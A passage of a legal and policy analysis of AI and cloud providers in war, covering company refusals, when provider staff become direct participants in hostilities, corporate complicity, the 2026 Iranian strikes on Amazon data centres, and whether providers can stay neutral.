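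The signatories want companies to stop supplying decision-support systems for targeting people. They also want companies to withhold such systems, including large language models, from other military decision-making until meaningful human control, accountability and transparency are possible. If every provider did this for every army, they would all come much closer to abstention.

The signatories also ask companies to avoid contracts with armies or armed groups that commit "possible violations of international law". This demand is harder to apply evenly, because almost any army in a long war faces credible allegations. Companies would have to either refuse nearly all armies or choose which allegations to take seriously.

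One company's refusal may have little effect, because an army can go elsewhere, as Unit 8200 apparently did. But the company is still responsible for what it supplies, and refusal would have more effect if several suppliers joined in. Contracts may prevent some of them from doing so. The signatories cite reports that Google and Amazon suspended their ordinary terms of service in contracts with the Israeli government. If the reports are accurate, Amazon might not have been able to cut off service as Microsoft did.

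### Whether companies can judge conduct in war

A company that cuts off customers for breaking international humanitarian law (IHL) has to know when they have broken it. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, doubt that the industry has the expertise. They found hardly any mention of IHL on the websites and recruitment pages of companies such as Palantir, Anduril and Anthropic. Whether a system's use is lawful also depends on who uses it, where and how, so its designers cannot guarantee that it will be used lawfully. They conclude that the obligation to respect IHL ultimately rests with states.

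Bruun and Goussac warn governments against trusting suppliers to deliver lawful systems. They do not argue that suppliers should keep serving everyone, but their point about expertise weakens the case for companies judging a customer's war. Companies also lack the facts they would need. A strike that kills civilians can be lawful if the expected military advantage was great enough, and only the army knows what its commander expected. Companies' judgments may also be prejudiced. Executives found the war in Ukraine an easy case partly because their customers, employees and governments largely agreed about it, and a company that relies on such agreement will tend to punish its home country's enemies.

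These objections are strong against a company that tries to judge individual airstrikes, but much weaker against one that enforces a plain term of its own contract. Microsoft had to decide whether a customer was probably storing intercepted calls from a whole population, not whether any attack was proportionate, and its lawyers found enough in the company's own records to act on. Outsiders can also supply information a company lacks. The Global Network Initiative notes that an allegation is far easier to investigate when it names a product, a customer and a harm.

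The state's responsibility also doesn't cancel the company's. A court would blame the army for an unlawful strike, but the supplier still decides whether to renew the contract, and renewing it after a credible report of abuse is also a judgement about the army. A company can avoid making such judgements only by not supplying armies.

The danger of prejudice is harder to address. Microsoft kept most of its business with Israel when it disabled services for one unit. If Microsoft found an American intelligence agency doing the same thing to foreign civilians, its rule would require it to disable that agency's services too, and it would risk the kind of retaliation Anthropic faced for refusing a contract term.

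## Whether a provider or its staff can become part of the war

Critics often say that a company that keeps supplying an army has joined the war. In law, that could mean any of three things, each with its own test: that the company has become a party to the conflict, that some of its employees are taking a direct part in the fighting, or that its managers share the guilt for a customer's crimes.

### Becoming a party to the conflict

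The parties to an armed conflict are states and organised armed groups. An organised armed group needs a command structure and the means to carry out sustained violence. A private military company with its own commanders and troops, such as Russia's Wagner Group, might qualify. A software company commands no fighters, so it doesn't qualify, however much an army depends on its product.

A state can join a war by helping one side, but it has to do more than send weapons. According to Kim Zetter's 2022 Zero Day article *Security Firms Aiding Ukraine During War Could Be Considered Participants in Conflict*, a state compromises its neutrality if it helps plan combat operations, provides help essential to them, or fights itself. Many lawyers set a similar threshold for becoming a party to the war. That is why American officials were careful in what they said about the Moskva, the Russian warship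 that Ukraine sank in April 2022. The United States had reportedly told Ukraine where the ship was, but officials said they had not known Ukraine would use the information to attack it.

Even if these standards applied to companies, selling an off-the-shelf model would not meet them. A provider whose engineers helped to plan a raid would come much closer. But the law would then apply to the engineers as individuals, and the question would be which state they were working for. No legal rule makes a company a belligerent because of what it sells.

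A company's actions could still call its home country's neutrality into question. Michael Schmitt, the international lawyer who defends qualified neutrality, told Zetter that if Microsoft's help to Ukraine was unneutral, the United States would be in breach for allowing it from American territory. Pwn All The Things' *No, Tech Companies and Cybersecurity Firms Aren't Close to Becoming Direct Participants*, a blog post that answered Zetter's article, accepts the principle. It adds that Russia could complain, the United States could stop the activity under its own criminal law, and American neutrality would be in doubt only if the government failed to act.

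### What counts as direct participation

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaty doesn't define a direct part. In 2009, after six years of consultations with experts, the ICRC published its Interpretive Guidance, which set out three elements. An act has to meet all of them:

- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
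- Direct causation: the harm follows directly from the act, or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
- Belligerent nexus: the specific design of the act is to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

Refugees who block a road needed by an army may cause the army real military harm, but their act lacks a belligerent nexus because they are only trying to escape.

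Most disputes over technology companies concern direct causation. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, explain how the Guidance applies this requirement. The harm has to follow from the act "in one causal step", and even an indispensable act can fail this test. People who make or pay for weapons do not participate directly, although the army could not fight without them. A lookout at an ambush does, even if the ambush would have succeeded anyway. Planting a homemade bomb is direct participation, but assembling its parts is not. Under the Guidance, the direct participants in a drone strike are the people who steer the aircraft, illuminate the target, collect the data, relay the orders and command the operation, although only a few of them cause harm by themselves.

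Schmitt has criticised the phrase "one causal step" as too vague, and he would include acts that are operationally essential to other people's attacks. The best argument for his approach is fairness to soldiers, who under the ICRC's stricter reading may not shoot at a civilian who has done a great deal to get them killed. The argument for the ICRC's reading is that widening the category of direct participation exposes more civilians, and anyone near them, to attack. Kubo Mačák's *Will the centre hold?* (2023) warns that civilian involvement in digital warfare is already eroding the distinction between civilians and combatants, though he thinks it amounts to direct participation only in narrow circumstances. The ICRC's reading seems preferable, especially for office workers, because an enemy can seldom tell what a programmer is working on, and in cases of doubt the law presumes that a civilian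 keeps protection.

Lawyers also disagree about how long civilians who take part in hostilities lose their protection from attack. The ICRC holds that they regain it between acts. Critics call this a "revolving door" and would let an army attack a repeat participant until that person stops for good. Under the critics' view, an engineer who helped with one strike a week could lawfully be attacked at home between strikes.

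### Four employees

Suppose North and South are at war and a provider in North sells its model to North's army. The table shows how the law probably applies to four of the provider's employees.

| Employee | ICRC's reading | Broader reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the general model | Keeps protection | Keeps protection |
| Answers customers' support requests | Keeps protection, with rare exceptions | Loses it if the help is essential to a particular attack |
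| Tunes a model for a named operation | Depends on how specific the operation is | Probably loses protection |
| Works with a targeting team during strikes | Loses protection if the work feeds into the strikes | Loses protection |

The employee who trains the general model is the easiest to rule out as a direct participant. The Guidance treats scientific research and design as building up an army's capacity, which harms the enemy only indirectly. The employee also doesn't design the model to hurt South. The Tallinn Manual, a leading but non-binding guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, concludes that a person who writes malware and posts it openly is not participating directly, even if someone uses it in the war. Training a general-purpose model is much further from the fighting than that.

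A support worker resets passwords and explains invoices for customers who include soldiers. The Tallinn experts also considered general computer maintenance too remote to count as direct participation in hostilities. But an officer might call during an air raid because the software that assigns missiles to targets has frozen. If the worker knows this and fixes the software while the aircraft wait, the repair is essential to the attack and might be an integral part of the operation even on the ICRC's reading. A worker who doesn't know what the call is about keeps protection from attack, because the Guidance does not count civilians who are totally unaware of their role as direct participants.

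The engineer who tunes a model for a named operation is the hardest case. The Guidance does not count weapons production as direct participation in hostilities unless it is an integral part of a specific military operation, and having a name does not make an operation specific. Tuning a model for the whole campaign in Iran resembles making ammunition for it. If the engineer works overnight on fresh images of six radar sites that North's aircraft will bomb at dawn, the tuning looks much more like part of the strike. The Tallinn experts considered a similar question about people who supply malware knowing that the recipient will use it in hostilities, and could not agree.

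*In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns that "an aggressive adversary" may argue that refining AI models used to identify military targets is direct participation. The paper comes from lawyers at Mayer Brown, a firm that advises companies on such risks. An enemy would very likely make this argument about the overnight engineer and might well be right. It might also make it about the employee who trained the general model, but with much less legal support.

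The employee who sits with North's targeting team asks the model which launchers have moved, checks the coordinates and passes them to the officer who orders the strike. This is close to the Guidance's example of a drone-strike crew. The employee loses protection from attack while doing this work, and also while preparing for it and travelling to and from it if those are integral to the operation. An engineer in the same room who only keeps the servers running has a better claim to protection, but it would help little because the headquarters is a military objective. South may bomb it with civilians inside, as long as the harm it expects to cause them is not excessive.

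Under the Pentagon's 2025 contracts, company engineers work with Pentagon staff on targeting systems, and they could be in any of the last three positions. It isn't clear from the published parts of the contracts what the engineers do during strikes.

When an officer asks a hosted model to summarise reports on a bunker, the model often responds without any action by the provider's staff. The rules on direct participation in hostilities apply to the acts of people, so a provider's product can contribute to a strike without any of its employees taking part in it.

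### When the software makes the decisions

The Guidance assumes that people make the important decisions in an attack. Saito and colleagues test this assumption with examples of civilians who use AI to attack an enemy's computers. The first is a volunteer in the IT Army of Ukraine, a group organised on Telegram that gained about 300,000 subscribers within weeks of Russia's invasion. The volunteer asks a language model to help write a script that floods a Russian military site with traffic, then edits the script and runs it. In the second example, an AI agent proposes each step of a break-in and the volunteer approves each one. The Guidance covers both volunteers because they take the decisive steps themselves.

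In the third example, the volunteer tells a team of AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics provider, starts them and walks away. Over the following hours or days, the agents choose the weaknesses, write the code and decide when to use it. Saito and colleagues argue that the volunteer's act is then many causal steps from the harm, and that it cannot be an integral part of a joint operation because no other people are involved. The Guidance would therefore put the volunteer in the same class as weapons manufacturers and financiers, which Saito and colleagues think defeats the Guidance's purpose. They reject the comparison with a mine or a computer worm, because the person who releases one has already fixed the rules it follows.

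They trace part of the problem to how much the person specifies at the start, because the law works well for specific instructions but badly for vague ones. Their five-level scale runs from instructions that name the target, the method and each step to instructions that give only an objective, such as disrupting an army's fuel supply.

The paper is right that the Guidance did not foresee such systems, but a court might not accept the paper's conclusion. The volunteer chose the enemy, intended the harm and started the attack, which seems closer to firing a weapon than to making one. The Guidance already covers attacks that cause harm much later and far away. Under the paper's reading, people would be better protected from attack if they gave their agents less precise instructions, and states would probably not tolerate that for long.

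The scale is most useful to an AI provider when people still carry out the strikes. Suppose an engineer sets up an agent to keep a target list current for North's army and goes home. Officers act on the list, so the engineer's work could be an integral part of their operation. If the engineer told the agent to watch six particular launchers before a planned raid, the work is part of that raid. If the agent was told only to keep track of South's air defences, the engineer has built a tool rather than contributed to a particular operation.

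Saito and colleagues propose that companies hosting agents log how specific each instruction was, which would help settle such cases. They concede that a volunteer running an agent at home would leave no record, and that companies would have little incentive to create evidence about hostile customers.

### The dispute of 2022 over security firms

The practical argument about technology workers began with firms that defended Ukraine's networks. By the time of Zetter's article, Microsoft said it had given $239 million in financial and technical help. Recorded Future had donated $10 million worth of software to Ukrainian agencies, along with access to its threat intelligence. Mauro Vignati, the ICRC's adviser on warfare technologies, had called the arrival of such companies on the digital battlefield a "worrisome trend" and warned that Russia could see those involved as participants.

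Zetter's legal experts disagreed about what kinds of help could make a company or its staff part of the war. Schmitt thought that companies could protect banks without difficulty, but that defending military networks might be a problem because it directly helped Ukraine keep fighting. Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, thought that neither removing Russian malware nor telling Ukraine about Russian hacking was direct participation. A firm's help could count as direct participation if it gave Ukraine the location of the Russian systems behind an attack and Ukraine then attacked those systems. Gill had no doubt that anyone who knowingly supplied coordinates for a strike like the one on the Moskva would be participating directly.

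Microsoft replied that it did only defensive work and saw no meaningful risk. Christopher Ahlberg, Recorded Future's chief executive, expected Russia to target weapons manufacturers long before it targeted his company.

Pwn All The Things argued that ordinary security work comes nowhere near making someone part of the war. Americans who build the rocket launchers sent to Ukraine do great harm to Russian forces, but too indirectly to count as taking part, and a security vendor's role is even less direct. A company may also serve Ukraine and turn Russia away, because "it's not a requirement that civilians be neutral".

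The rebuttal is right about most firms, mainly because their work is too indirect. Its argument that defensive work causes too little harm to reach the threshold is weaker. The Guidance sets no minimum amount of military harm, and a defensive act can cause such harm. An analyst who removes Russian army malware from a Ukrainian command network in the middle of a battle causes some military harm, fairly directly and in order to help Ukraine. Gill would still not call that direct participation, but it is a much closer case than the rebuttal suggests. It is easier to argue that clearing malware from an electricity supplier before it causes a blackout is not direct participation, because the Guidance excludes acts that protect civilians against unlawful violence.

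Neither side of this argument would protect people who pass on targets. Under the rebuttal's reasoning, a company that works out coordinates itself and sends them to an army would probably be participating in the war, but a company that only sells the means and leaves the army to use them would not. Judging by the evidence so far, Anthropic seems to have been the second kind of company in the Iran war.

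The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's response to the Iran-linked user. Closing the account was not participation, because under the Guidance, refusing to help a belligerent does not count as harming it. Telling American authorities about the naval handbooks was probably not participation either, unless the information was an integral part of a particular operation. But an investigator who passed on the user's location so that American forces could bomb it would probably be participating.

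### Managers and their customers' crimes

A manager can be guilty of helping to commit a war crime without becoming a lawful target. Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem (2026) point out in *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* that the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), applies only to individuals. They add that people, including developers and programmers, can use AI as a tool for committing crimes. *Of Code and Consequence* notes that a proposal to put companies under the ICC failed. ICC prosecutors therefore have to charge a particular executive, engineer or salesperson, although some countries' own courts can also prosecute companies.

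A supplier can be guilty of assisting a crime only if someone else committed or attempted one. Deliberately attacking a school is a war crime. Bombing one in the honest belief that it is part of a naval base may breach the duty to check targets, but it generally isn't a war crime. Unless it turns out that someone knew the building in Minab was a school, a supplier probably assisted a terrible mistake, not a crime. The ICC would also have trouble hearing the case, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Companies that supplied the Israeli army face a more realistic risk, because the court claims jurisdiction over crimes in the Palestinian territories.

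Criminal liability also depends on what the supplier had in mind. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers a person who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A cloud salesperson who only wants the commission probably lacks that purpose. Under Article 25(3)(d), however, a person who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose need only act "in the knowledge of the intention of the group to commit the crime", as quoted on CJAD's *Common purpose* page. Rethinking SLIC's *An Arms Trade Case at the International Criminal Court* argues that lawyers often treat the purpose test as the only one and so make suppliers look safer than they are.

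Other courts have relied on knowledge too. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm sold the poison gas Zyklon B, and his deputy Karl Weinbacher, because they knew the SS was using it to murder people. Both were hanged. Zyklon B was also an ordinary pesticide, so selling a general-purpose product is no defence once the seller knows that a particular buyer is using it to commit crimes.

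Most targeting is lawful, so a manager can know that an army uses a model for targeting without knowing that the army commits crimes. The manager's legal risk grows if they renew the contract after detailed reports of crimes come out. Managers have an uncomfortable incentive not to investigate, because doing so could give prosecutors more evidence of what they knew. Wilmshurst and colleagues instead recommend that companies have robust procedures for finding out whether they are taking part in harmful cyber activity.

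Legal scholars are still working out how far these rules apply. *Corporate Complicity in International Criminal Law* (Aksenova, 2021) examined both provisions after the ICC received a submission about European companies that armed the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) use the examples of Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli decision-support systems, to argue that judges should adapt the existing rules on accomplices and commanders. They reject strict liability, which would hold people responsible without proof of fault. Commanders' liability is a poor fit for providers, because their managers have no authority over the soldiers who use the product. The rules on accomplices fit better, and *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law blog, considers whether they could apply to providers of AI targeting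 systems.

No court appears to have tried an AI provider's managers for a customer's war crimes. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft allegedly complicit in war crimes*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute accuses the three companies of complicity in Gaza, saying they went beyond selling general-purpose tools and worked with the Israeli army on intelligence and targeting. A prosecutor would have to prove this accusation against named individuals. The nearest precedent is from 2021, when French judges charged the former head of Amesys with complicity in torture. The company had sold internet surveillance equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya.

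### Advice to companies

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) expects suppliers' staff to get closer to the fighting. SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), by Laura Bruun and Marta Bo, notes that companies have maintained weapons and trained armies for centuries, but that many AI systems will need constant monitoring, updates and refinement while an army is using them. An army that does not fully understand its system will also depend on the supplier's advice. Many suppliers are new to the arms market and to the law of war.

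SIPRI's point creates a dilemma for providers that want to control how armies use their models. Anthropic had no such control in the Iran war, so its staff were only remotely connected to the strikes. OpenAI keeps more control through filters that its own engineers update. Updating a filter is not direct participation, but adjusting a model at a unit's request during an operation may well be. To oversee military use without that risk, a provider would have to separate the engineers who check that use from those who help with it.

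In June 2026 the ICRC encouraged technology companies to assess how their products might be used in armed conflict, avoid contributing to violations and reduce the risks to civilians.

Jonathan Horowitz, an ICRC legal adviser writing in a personal capacity for Just Security, recommends that companies train their decision-makers in the law and audit whether any employee's work might count as direct participation in hostilities. Companies that want their staff to stay protected from attack should make sure that nobody does such work, and can tell the warring parties that nobody does. A company willing to put that protection at risk should at least warn its employees. Horowitz also advises separating military from civilian services where possible, which matters most for servers. Hickey and colleagues add that companies should publish their red lines and teach employees how their public statements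 could mislead an enemy.

This advice works only if the enemy respects the law. Pwn All The Things notes that Russia could ignore the law, or respond with sanctions, prosecutions and cyberattacks whether or not the targets are civilians.

The advice is about safety and lawful conduct, and a company could follow all of it without being neutral. It could audit every job, keep its engineers out of headquarters, publish its rules and still sell its model to only one of the armies. Anthropic did not abstain in the Iran war, since it let the American military use Claude in a targeting system, but there is no public evidence that any of its employees took a direct part in the hostilities. A firm gives up neutrality in the ordinary sense as soon as it agrees to such work, but its employees lose legal protection only if their own work becomes part of a particular operation and, on the ICRC's reading,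 only while they are doing it.

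## When data centres become targets

A building can lose its protection from attack because of what a customer does inside it, whereas employees lose theirs through their own actions. General-purpose AI models run in data centres, large buildings full of networked computers called servers. In 2026 Iran became the first warring party known to have deliberately attacked commercial data centres.

### The strikes of 2026

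On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that belonged to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, when it struck nearby. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts the UAE strikes before sunrise. But MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Units in Bahrain, UAE Face Connectivity Issues Says Report* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, puts the first at about 4:30 in the afternoon, Dubai time. That was 4:30 in the morning at Amazon's headquarters in Seattle, which may explain the discrepancy.

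Amazon at first said only that "objects" had struck a building and started a fire. It confirmed the drone strikes on 2 March. EnterpriseAM, a business news site whose own website went down for a time, reported outages or poor performance at the ride and delivery company Careem, the food-delivery service Talabat, the trading app Sarwa and the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay. Some banking services failed too. Careem recovered overnight by moving its systems to Amazon data centres elsewhere.

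Amazon groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three separate zones no more than 100 kilometres apart, so that a fire or power cut in one zone should not stop the others. Fortune (2026) notes that its guards and fences are meant to keep out intruders, not missiles. The damage in Bahrain spread across several zones, which InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports was more than the backup design could withstand. In September Amazon gave up on restoring data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or in a single UAE zone. Most of its UAE customers had already restarted elsewhere from backups or copied data, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

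Iran's data centres were also attacked. Moffet and Travers write in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March. SMEX, a Beirut digital rights group, cites civil society reports that one of them was linked to the Revolutionary Guards, the force that had attacked Amazon. Much less is public about these strikes than about the ones in the Gulf.

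The Guards then widened their threats. On 11 March the Iranian news agency Tasnim listed about 30 sites in the region linked to American technology companies. On 31 March the Guards named 18 companies and threatened to destroy one of their facilities for every further assassination in Iran, starting at 8 pm Tehran time on 1 April. According to IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*, the list included Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir, as well as Tesla, the bank JP Morgan and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. The Next Web's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets* (2026) adds Amazon, but that would bring the total to 19. Iran separately threatened Stargate, the AI campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi.

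If Amazon was left off the list, that did not protect it. Around 1 April, Iran hit another Amazon facility in Bahrain, and on 2 April the Guards claimed to have destroyed an Amazon data centre there in retaliation for assassinations. After an interim ceasefire collapsed, the Guards struck again. The conflict monitor ACLED, cited by ICT Business, recorded attacks on a site in Askar on 18 and 21 July and on another in Zallaq on 24 July. Satellite images show damage at both. The telecoms company Batelco runs the Askar building, where Amazon is a tenant.

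### When a data centre is a military objective

A military objective must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. In *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, published by Just Security, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt apply both requirements to the March strikes.

To satisfy the first part, the particular building must serve the armed forces now, or there must be good evidence that it soon will. A contract between its owner and an army is not enough. Amazon is one of four companies that share the Pentagon's main cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, but that does not make every Amazon building military. A data centre that processes intelligence, helps plan operations or runs military AI plainly qualifies, but one that stores the personnel files of park rangers does not, even if the rangers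 work for a branch of the army.

Under the second part, the advantage must be concrete and military. An attacker may not count economic damage or the enemy's embarrassment towards this. Klonowska and Schmitt consider the first part fairly easy to meet, so the second does more to protect buildings.

The phrase "in the circumstances at the time" matters for AI models because developers often train a model in one place and run it in another. According to The Intercept, Anthropic built Claude partly with 500,000 chips in an $11 billion Amazon data centre in Indiana. Past training would not make the Indiana site a military objective, even though American forces used Claude against Iran, because destroying the site would not take Claude away from them. A data centre running Claude for Central Command's planners would be a military objective. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer at Harvard,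 told The Intercept that the Indiana site could become one too if engineers there were tuning a model that forces were using in operations.

The prevailing view, shared by the Pentagon's law of war manual, is that an attacker unsure what a building is for must treat it as civilian. Iranian state television said the Guards had struck the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces. Klonowska and Schmitt object that an army has to identify a site's role before attacking it.

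It is still unclear whether any army was using the Amazon sites. The Pentagon generally requires its cloud suppliers to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises, so the Gulf sites are less likely to have stored American military data. They might have run military AI tools, because a nearby data centre responds faster. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the sites. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, found no public information that the sites had contributed to military operations. If Iran had no better evidence than Amazon's contracts, the strikes were unlawful regardless of what the buildings contained.

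The same test applies to data centres in Tehran. A data centre does not become a military objective just because it is linked to the Revolutionary Guards, but it would if it ran their drone operations.

### Shared buildings

Most lawyers agree that when an army uses part of a building, the whole building becomes a military objective. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* also supports a minority view that the rest stays civilian if the attacker can identify the military part and hit only that. If a campus has several separate buildings, the attacker has to judge each one individually.

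Lawyers disagree more about the civilian property inside a shared building. An attacker still has to weigh civilian harm against the military advantage, but the United States and Israel hold that the civilian parts of an indivisible building do not count towards that harm. The ICRC says they do, and that the attacker also has to look for a way to spare those parts.

In an invented example, a data centre in North holds 10,000 servers in 500 racks. North's army rents 200 of the servers, in ten racks, to run a model that summarises intercepted messages. Some of the other 9,800 hold the records of three hospitals. The army keeps copies of everything in another city and could restart there in six hours. South is considering a missile strike on the data centre at night, when six technicians are on duty.

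The army uses only 2 per cent of the servers, but the law sets no minimum share, so the building can be a military objective. UNIDIR agrees with Klonowska and Schmitt that backups don't change this. But Klonowska and Schmitt say backups reduce the advantage that South may weigh against civilian harm. Here, that advantage is leaving the army without summaries for six hours.

| What the strike might harm | American and Israeli view | ICRC's view |
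|---|---|---|
| The 9,800 civilian servers | Not weighed | Weighed |
| The six technicians | Weighed | Weighed |
| Patients hurt because hospitals lose their records | Weighed if foreseeable | Weighed if foreseeable |
| Shoppers who cannot pay by card | Not weighed | Not weighed |

On the ICRC's view, the strike is probably unlawful, because a six-hour delay is a small gain compared with the loss of 9,800 civilian servers. It could become lawful if North needed the summaries for an attack planned for the next morning. On the American view, the decision depends mainly on harm to the technicians and the patients. South only has to weigh harm it could foresee, and it may not know that the hospitals are customers, since cloud companies rarely reveal who uses which building.

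South could not easily aim at the army's racks. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* reports that one Amazon site lost 14 racks, and that flooding from the fire-suppression system and failed cooling did further damage. If South's missile also destroyed 14 racks, and South didn't know which ten of the building's 500 racks were the army's, it would destroy on average about 0.3 army racks (14 × 10 ÷ 500). To be sure of stopping the army's work, South would have to disable the whole building. In the ICRC's view, it would first have to consider less harmful methods, such as hacking the army's account.

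North's army could also move its work to another site that evening. The building would then be civilian again, and a strike based on the previous day's intelligence would hit a hospital's records but nothing of military value.

Moffet and Travers are stricter than either view. They argue that bombing a shared data centre risks being indiscriminate because a bomb cannot be aimed at particular servers, and they consider attacks on data centres generally prohibited. Their position goes too far for a building that an army relies on heavily, but it fits cases like the example well.

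Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object" under the law of armed conflict. If it isn't, an attacker would not have to count the permanent loss of a company's files in Bahrain, only the broken machines and any physical harm that followed.

### Keeping military and civilian computing apart

The law also requires the side that might be attacked to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. For computing, this means keeping military work away from civilian work where possible. Moffet and Travers compare a shared data centre to a munitions factory in a residential area, and argue that states must physically separate military and civilian data centres. UNIDIR leaves open whether the law requires strict separation.

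Klonowska and Schmitt describe three degrees to which an army can separate its computing from civilian services. An army can stay out of commercial data centres altogether. South Korea keeps sensitive defence documents and plans in a centre of its own, so when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. An army can also use commercial suppliers but keep its work in separate buildings, such as the self-contained modular units that Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If neither is possible, it can at least avoid sites that also serve hospitals and banks.

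Some suppliers already keep the Pentagon's work separate. Microsoft reserves two groups of data centres, in Iowa and Virginia, for the department's exclusive use, and Amazon and Oracle have similar arrangements. Google, by contrast, says the Pentagon uses both its ordinary public cloud and isolated networks, depending on how sensitive the data is.

The main drawback of full separation is idle capacity. A shared cloud is cheap because customers are busy at different times, whereas an army with its own buildings has to buy enough chips for its busiest day and leave many unused on other days. It also can no longer move its work to any of dozens of regions when a site fails. Israel has justified its use of commercial clouds by saying state-owned centres could not give it the same storage and advanced chips. UNIDIR thinks only commercial companies can currently manage computing on the scale modern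 armies want.

Providers may also find it hard to know what to separate. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, of the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud systems are often opaque "even to providers themselves". Google executives worried that they would be unable to tell how the Israeli military was using their cloud. With general-purpose models there is the further difficulty that an ordinary hosted model usually answers many customers on the same pool of machines, so there may be no particular 200 servers that only the army uses. To separate military use, the provider would have to run a second copy of the model on other machines and keep military users off the first.

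These are good reasons to doubt that every army could separate all its military computing from civilian systems. They apply less to the United States, which already keeps much of its classified work in dedicated buildings. A small state that depends on one commercial cloud region has a better excuse, though it could still keep its targeting work off the servers that run its hospitals.

Separating military from civilian computing does not make everyone safer. A data centre that only the Pentagon uses is a much clearer target than a shared one, and people who live near it bear the risk. UNIDIR warns that an army that moves its computing abroad may bring the war to a country that had stayed out of it. The Guards' attacks on the Gulf sites helped make the UAE and Bahrain parties to an armed conflict with Iran.

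SMEX wants a "clear firewall" between military and civilian uses, and openness about who is responsible for what happens inside data centres. But a public list of the buildings that serve an army would also be a list of targets. A provider could more safely publish the sites where it accepts no military work, although an enemy would still have to believe it. The ICRC's proposed digital emblem would mark only medical and relief systems, so it would not cover an ordinary civilian data centre.

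### What a company says about itself

The Guards threatened companies, accusing American technology and AI firms of being the main element in designing and tracking assassination targets. That may be partly true of some firms on the list, but it does not justify bombing a Tesla office or a JP Morgan branch. Under the law, an attacker may not treat a whole industry as a military objective and must assess each building separately.

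RUSI offers three explanations for the March strikes: Iran wanted to hurt the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, to affect or learn about military capabilities, or to disrupt ordinary life. Only damage to military capabilities could count as a military advantage. The United States takes a broader view than most states and would allow attacks on objects that "sustain" an enemy's war, such as oil exports that pay for it. Iran could try to use this argument against American companies, but the link between a Bahraini customer's cloud bill and the bombing of Iran is very remote.

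The Guards also presented the strikes as retaliation. Customary law does not entirely rule out reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make an enemy obey the law. But a reprisal must be a proportionate last resort directed only at the state responsible for the original violation, and neither the UAE nor Bahrain had carried out the assassinations.

If a contractor runs a targeting system on a provider's servers, the enemy could lawfully attack the site, subject to the limits on civilian harm. This is true even if the provider has declared itself neutral and does not know about the system.

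Taking a side also does not make a company's buildings targets. Anthropic and OpenAI openly favour the United States and its allies, but a data centre that ran their models only for pharmacies and schools would still be civilian, and so would the companies' offices.

A reputation for neutrality might still help in practice against an enemy that chooses targets to send a message. RUSI thinks the March strikes were mostly a warning to everyone who supports American military power, and a company that supplied neither army would be a less obvious target. But a company's reputation does not protect it from attacks aimed at its tenants. Batelco was not among the 18 companies the Guards named, yet Iran hit its building in Askar twice, apparently because Amazon's equipment was inside.

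## Ways a provider could try to stay neutral

A provider might want to stay neutral to keep its customers' trust or because it thinks neutrality is right, even though neutrality may not keep its buildings safe. It could refuse every army, sell to all of them, or apply the same rule to all of them. It could also leave its business as it is and set up a separate service for relief work.

### Refuse every army

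A provider that wanted to stay out of all wars would ban military customers in its public terms and give up the right to make exceptions. It would also bar cloud companies and contractors from giving militaries access to its models, since Claude reached American officers through Palantir. It would need investigators to find armies that signed up under other names.

OpenAI prohibited military use until January 2024, Google pledged not to build weapons and kept that pledge for almost seven years, and Moonshot's terms for Kimi still exclude any military-related purpose. In 2023, the ICRC asked for less than a ban, urging technology companies to "prevent or minimize" military use of their civilian services, according to The Record's *Red Cross says tech companies should protect civilians during conflicts*.

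A ban would not stop a contractor from using a model to write ordinary software and then putting that software into a weapon. Nor would it stop people who ignore the rules, such as the cell in northern Yemen that was already breaking Anthropic's rules when it worked on a ballistic missile. Many civilian uses also have military value. For example, a railway that plans its timetable with a model may carry tanks as well as commuters. Hickey and colleagues warn that when a government buys an ordinary commercial product, the company may be able to separate military from civilian work only at the level of the individual user.

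A complete ban would also shut out an army's doctors, whom the Geneva Conventions protect. The provider could exempt them, but it would have to check that a question about blood supplies came from a field hospital and not from an officer planning an offensive.

### Sell to both sides

To serve warring armies equally, a provider would offer them the same model at the same price, with the same support, and tune it for neither. It would also keep each army's requests secret from the other army and from the provider's own government. No major provider is known to have offered two opposing armies a hosted service on these terms, and the closest alternative is to release a model's weights openly.

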